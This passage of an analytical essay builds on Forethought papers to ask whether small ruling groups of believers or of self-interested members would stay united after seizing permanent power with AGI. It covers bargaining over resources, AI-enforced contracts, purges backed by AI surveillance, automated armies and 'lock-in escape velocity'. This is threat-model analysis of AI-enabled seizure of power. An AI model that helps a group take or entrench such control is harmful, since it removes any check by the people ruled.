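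A value-driven group with AI staff can avoid taking in careerists like those who joined the Bolsheviks after 1917. Its members also gain nothing by getting rid of a colleague who agrees with them, even if they no longer need him. But a colleague who disagrees is in more danger than he would be without AI. The Bolsheviks employed the old army's officers, whom many of them distrusted, because they had too few commanders of their own. A movement with an automated army would not have that reason to tolerate people it distrusts.

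Forethought imagines an extreme version, in which Stalin copies his own mind, or trains an AGI to imitate him closely, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. It argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. This is more convincing if the leader is committed to an ideology than if he mainly wants personal power. Copies of a leader who wants a particular kind of world would share that goal whichever of them was in charge, but copies of a leader who wants to rule would compete with each other for power. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, so copies of him might turn on each other too.

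### Why abundance satisfies some people and not others

According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the people who decide how society goes after AGI could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Unlike a sect of eighty people, such a group could afford almost any side payment. But a payment works only if the recipient still wants something money can buy. Most people's appetite for food, houses and comfort falls off quickly as they get richer, while some values are never satisfied. A person who wants as many happy beings as possible may value resources linearly, so that twice as many galaxies are twice as good.

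Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example about the United States and China that applies equally well to two factions of a ruling group. Each side has an even chance of winning a contest for power. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they can agree beforehand to take 5,000 each. If each tenfold increase in resources matters equally to them, the contest is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100, which is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. Both sides should therefore strongly prefer the agreement.

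Forethought assumes both sides think this way. Someone with linear values would instead take the plain average of 10,000 and 1, which is 5,000.5, and refuse any guaranteed share below that.

| The two factions | The least each would accept | Can they divide 10,000 peacefully? |
|---|---|---|
| Both want comfort | 100 and 100 | Yes, in almost any proportion |
| One wants comfort, the other has linear values | 100 and 5,000.5 | Yes, if the second gets most of it |
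| Both have linear values, for different ends | 5,000.5 and 5,000.5 | No, they are 1 unit short |

The two linear factions come so close to a deal that the cost of fighting decides whether they reach one. If a war would destroy a fifth of the winner's resources, each side would settle for 4,000.5, so both would accept an even split. Linear believers therefore have a reason to keep the peace only to the extent that fighting is wasteful, and a quick seizure of power with AI might waste very little. For the comfort-seekers, Forethought calculates that an even split stays acceptable to both sides until one side's chance of winning rises above about 92%. With linear values and no waste, the side with the better chance always prefers fighting to an even split.

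Some values, though, are easier to satisfy than some selfish wants. A member who wants to protect the Earth's forests, or to live by scripture among fellow believers, needs only a tiny part of one galaxy. A selfish member might want to collect galaxies or to have more monuments than a rival, both examples from Forethought. The wish to outdo a rival is especially hard to satisfy, because making everyone richer doesn't put anyone further ahead of the others. Competition for office has the same problem, since there is only one top post however rich the state is.

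There is some evidence that great wealth does not satisfy all of people's private wants. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, could earn $800 billion a year from it without spending the capital, but give away only around $50 billion, or 6% of that. People in the scenario could be a million times richer than today's billionaires, so this is weak evidence about what they would want.

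Payments can also offend people, as they did the absolutists in the surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, and a larger payment would presumably not have helped.

### Dividing the galaxies

A ruling group could give each faction its own resources instead of paying dissenters to accept one policy. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people would be content to make the Milky Way a pleasant place to live, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy that humans can reach. Each side would have a future close to the best it can imagine.

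This arrangement works so well because one side wants little. Two linear factions can also settle a dispute by splitting the resources, if each cares only about how much of the right thing exists and not about what the other does with its half. Each then gets half of what it wanted, which may be better than risking getting nothing.

Dividing the universe would leave other disputes unresolved. A member who believes some practice is an atrocity wherever it happens cannot accept a settlement that permits it in half the universe. A movement whose creed allows only one legitimate authority cannot accept a settlement that creates two. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi and the leader of Jabhat al-Nusra wanted much the same state, but they disagreed about whether al-Baghdadi had authority over both groups, and giving each of them half of the state would have conceded that point.

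People who care about what happens everywhere are also easier to threaten than people who want only their own comfort. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals on a large scale unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Former comrades would be good at this kind of extortion because they know exactly what the other side cannot bear.

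Factions can sometimes do better by trading than by simply dividing the resources. If one group cares about pleasure and another about wisdom, both might fill their galaxies with people who are happy and wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that the gain is limited. If two factions with linear values each hold half of the resources, each can already achieve half of the value it would get from controlling everything, so even a perfect trade can at most double that.

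Groups with nearly the same creed may gain least from making deals. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship most but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about nature. Annie can easily make a deal with Claudia, for instance by worshipping somewhere that keeps its forests. Annie and Bob have nothing to trade, because both think that nobody can worship two gods at once. If neither minds the other's worship, they could still part peacefully, as Hutterite colonies do, but they would then be two groups. A value-driven movement that splits over one article of its creed is likely to be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

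Shared goals, however, should make a value-driven group more cohesive. In the 2026 paper, Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and who value a private use of it, such as simulated copies of themselves, a thousand times as much as a shared good. Alone, each would choose the private use. If they all agree to produce the shared good, each gets a million galaxies devoted to something they value a thousandth as much, which leaves them a thousand times better off. A group of ten gains from such an agreement only if its members value the shared good more than a tenth as much as their private projects. Members of a value-driven group joined to pursue a shared good, so they should easily meet this condition. Ten profiteers with a faint wish to relieve poverty would not, and they would have no common project to keep them together.

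### Contracts without a court

Cartels and drug traffickers cannot sue a partner who cheats them, but Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible and very easy to negotiate. According to its companion essay, two countries making a permanent treaty would each have to verify that all of the other's military and police systems follow it, which would require researchers to understand the inner workings of AI systems far better than they do now. Factions of a ruling group would have to verify the same things about each other.

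An interest-driven group would probably benefit more from such contracts. Its worst problem is that any majority can vote to take a minority's share, and a contract that permanently fixed the shares would prevent this. The lysine producers kept the peace with a much cruder scheme. Believers could also sign a contract, but it would bind only their actions. A member who thinks his colleague's share is going to an evil purpose will still think so, and will look for a way out.

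The members would also have to sign a power-sharing deal early. Forethought points out that such a deal is attractive while nobody knows who would win without it, but a side that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break it. The two sides could grow at the same pace and answer small breaches with small retaliation, somewhat as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear weapons and monitored each other by satellite. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their own makers, or give the agreement an expiry date. But they would be relying on untested measures during the most dangerous period.

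AI might also give small sects a judge that both sides of a doctrinal dispute accept, which they have nearly always lacked. In the same paper, Forethought describes a wager over a moral question, to be judged by a future AI model from a developer that both people roughly trust. They agree on the wording of the question, the date and some tests of the model's fairness, and they cancel the wager if the model reaches no conclusion. Two factions could settle a point of doctrine in the same way.

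Factions might not want an AI to settle their disputes. They would have to negotiate which model to ask and how to word the question, and a leader who owes his position to his reading of the doctrine would be giving that position up. People may also ignore advice they dislike. Forethought notes that politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, and it doubts that most people will follow the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. If each faction trains its own adviser on its own version of the creed, AI advice will make both factions more confident.

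### Purges and the motive for them

AI could read the ten members' messages and follow their movements with little effort, which would make secret plots much harder. In both value-driven and interest-driven groups, members would then keep quiet whether or not they agreed, as Soviet officials did once leaving had become deadly. The ten might look united while fearing one another. If one of them controls the surveillance alone, he can remove the others one at a time, as Stalin did, and may end up ruling alone.

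In one respect, believers have a stronger motive for a purge than self-interested members do. Suppose ten members hold equal shares of the resources, and nine of them could safely remove the tenth and split what he had. If the nine are self-interested, each one's share rises from 10% to 11.1%. That is worth little to someone who already has more than he can spend, and certainly less than the risk of being purged next. Now suppose the nine are believers and the tenth is a heretic who would have used his share for something they consider worthless. Removing him raises the share of resources devoted to what they consider the right purpose from 90% to 100%. Each believer counts that as a gain of ten percentage points, nine times the self-interested member's gain, and its value to him does not shrink as the group gets richer.

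Many creeds forbid members to turn on a comrade, and members of a value-driven group have nothing to gain by acting against someone who shares their values. However, the United Red Army began punishing its members for shortcomings that nobody outside the group could have detected.

### When a decision looks permanent

A defeated faction in an ordinary party can hope to win later. Lenin accepted his defeat on the membership clause in 1903 and went on to fight for control of appointments at the same congress. The threat of permanent control takes this hope away, possibly long before anybody has the technology for permanent rule. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where a government that can keep power for ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those to secure another forty. A dispute over who runs things for the next few years might therefore decide who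 runs them forever.

In an interest-driven group, this makes each member fear being left out for good, so he will demand a guarantee. The calculation with 100 and 5,000 units suggests that the others have enough to give him one.

In a value-driven group, permanence makes small differences of doctrine important. Two members may agree completely that the aim is the greatest possible wellbeing, but to act on that across many galaxies, Forethought explains, they must also agree on what wellbeing is, which kinds of mind produce the most of it from given resources, and which experiences are best. There are perhaps thousands of defensible answers, and Forethought sees no reason why people with different starting intuitions should reach the same ones. A movement does not have to discuss these questions until it has won, and by then it no longer has a common enemy to distract its members.

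In the line-of-doctrine model, the range of views that one official line can hold together depends on the ratio of the benefit of belonging, B, to the strength of conviction, k. If a million galaxies are at stake instead of one planet, a mistake in the doctrine matters a million times more, but the company of friends is worth the same. So k rises much faster than that part of B, and the group can hold together a narrower range of views. The exception is a member who thinks the group's success is the only way to get anything he values, because then B rises too.

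People might eventually be able to edit their own convictions as well. Forethought suggests that a zealot might choose to make his faith unshakeable, or that a party member might permanently fix his loyalty to prove its depth. This would be a more effective test of commitment than any sect has ever had, and a purity spiral could push everyone into taking it. If all ten members fixed exactly the same beliefs, they could never develop doctrinal differences, but if the beliefs they fixed differed even slightly, they could never compromise.

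Leaders who live indefinitely would make cohesion easier in some ways and harder in others. A movement whose founder never dies has no succession to fight over, but it can still split. The Shining Path split over Abimael Guzmán's call for peace talks while he was alive to interpret his own doctrine. Old grievances would also last longer if nobody died, because no new generation would take over. Sutton and Chaves thought that resentment of a church merger faded through this kind of turnover.

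Once an AGI enforces the constitution, a split may no longer be possible for either kind of group. Most of the danger therefore lies in the period before that, when everyone can see the decision coming and some members can still prevent it.

### The case for each kind of group

If the ten believers really want the same world, they have nothing to divide, because every galaxy any of them controls goes to the same use. Although linear values make enemies of people who disagree, they make very close allies of people who agree. It would not matter much which of the ten was in charge, outsiders could not bribe any of them, and they could manage without contracts because none of them would gain by cheating. An interest-driven group lacks these advantages, and if its contracts fail, only fear holds it together, as with the junta of three in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

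An interest-driven group might be more cohesive because its members need to agree only on their shares. Ten people who want long, safe and luxurious lives can all have them for a tiny fraction of the group's wealth. Each would rather take a hundredth of that wealth for certain than gamble on an even chance of all of it. They have no reason to discuss how distant galaxies should be used, which is the question most likely to divide a value-driven group.

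A value-driven group would be more cohesive if its members agree even on details that the movement has never had to discuss, if they care little about those details, or if each is content to pursue his own version in his own share. General agreement is not enough, since the American Trotskyists who split in 1940 had read the same books. An interest-driven group would be more cohesive if its members' wants can be satisfied and if they can enforce an agreement before one of them can take everything. People who seize a state may not fit that description. Forethought expects that global dictators are more likely than most people to be narcissistic or sadistic, and such a person may want supremacy, which he cannot share. A group of people who all want to be first would probably be the least cohesive.

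The conditions for cohesion look harder for believers to meet, at least when their creed is ambitious, so an interest-driven group would be more cohesive if its members wanted comfort and their contracts worked. If contracts could not be enforced, a small group of believers who trusted each other would probably do better. Real groups would include both kinds of members. Nine people who want comfort can easily coexist with one ambitious believer if they let him have most of the distant galaxies, but two ambitious believers with incompatible plans could break up the same group.

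### United behind what?

A cohesive ruling group may be very bad for everybody else. Believers can agree on a monstrous aim, and if no soldier or official can refuse their orders, the defections that have helped to bring down bad regimes will not happen. Self-interested rulers may do less active harm but still waste nearly everything. Forethought illustrates this with $100 trillion and ten billion people, who each care a lot about basic comforts, quite a lot about simulated copies of themselves, and very slightly about a shared good such as new and flourishing civilisations. A single ruler with these preferences spends $400 on comforts, the rest on copies of himself, and nothing on the shared good. A group of ten would behave like the single ruler. If all ten billion people hold equal shares and can make an agreement, $99 trillion goes to the shared good. The preferences are invented, and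 other plausible ones give different results.

The compromises that keep ten rulers together do nothing for people outside the group. Outsiders might be better off if the group split peacefully. Forethought argues that two systems are probably better than one because people could compare them and the two could trade, whereas people under a single autocrat might have nowhere else to go. But a violent split between factions with automated armies could be worse for everyone than either faction ruling alone.
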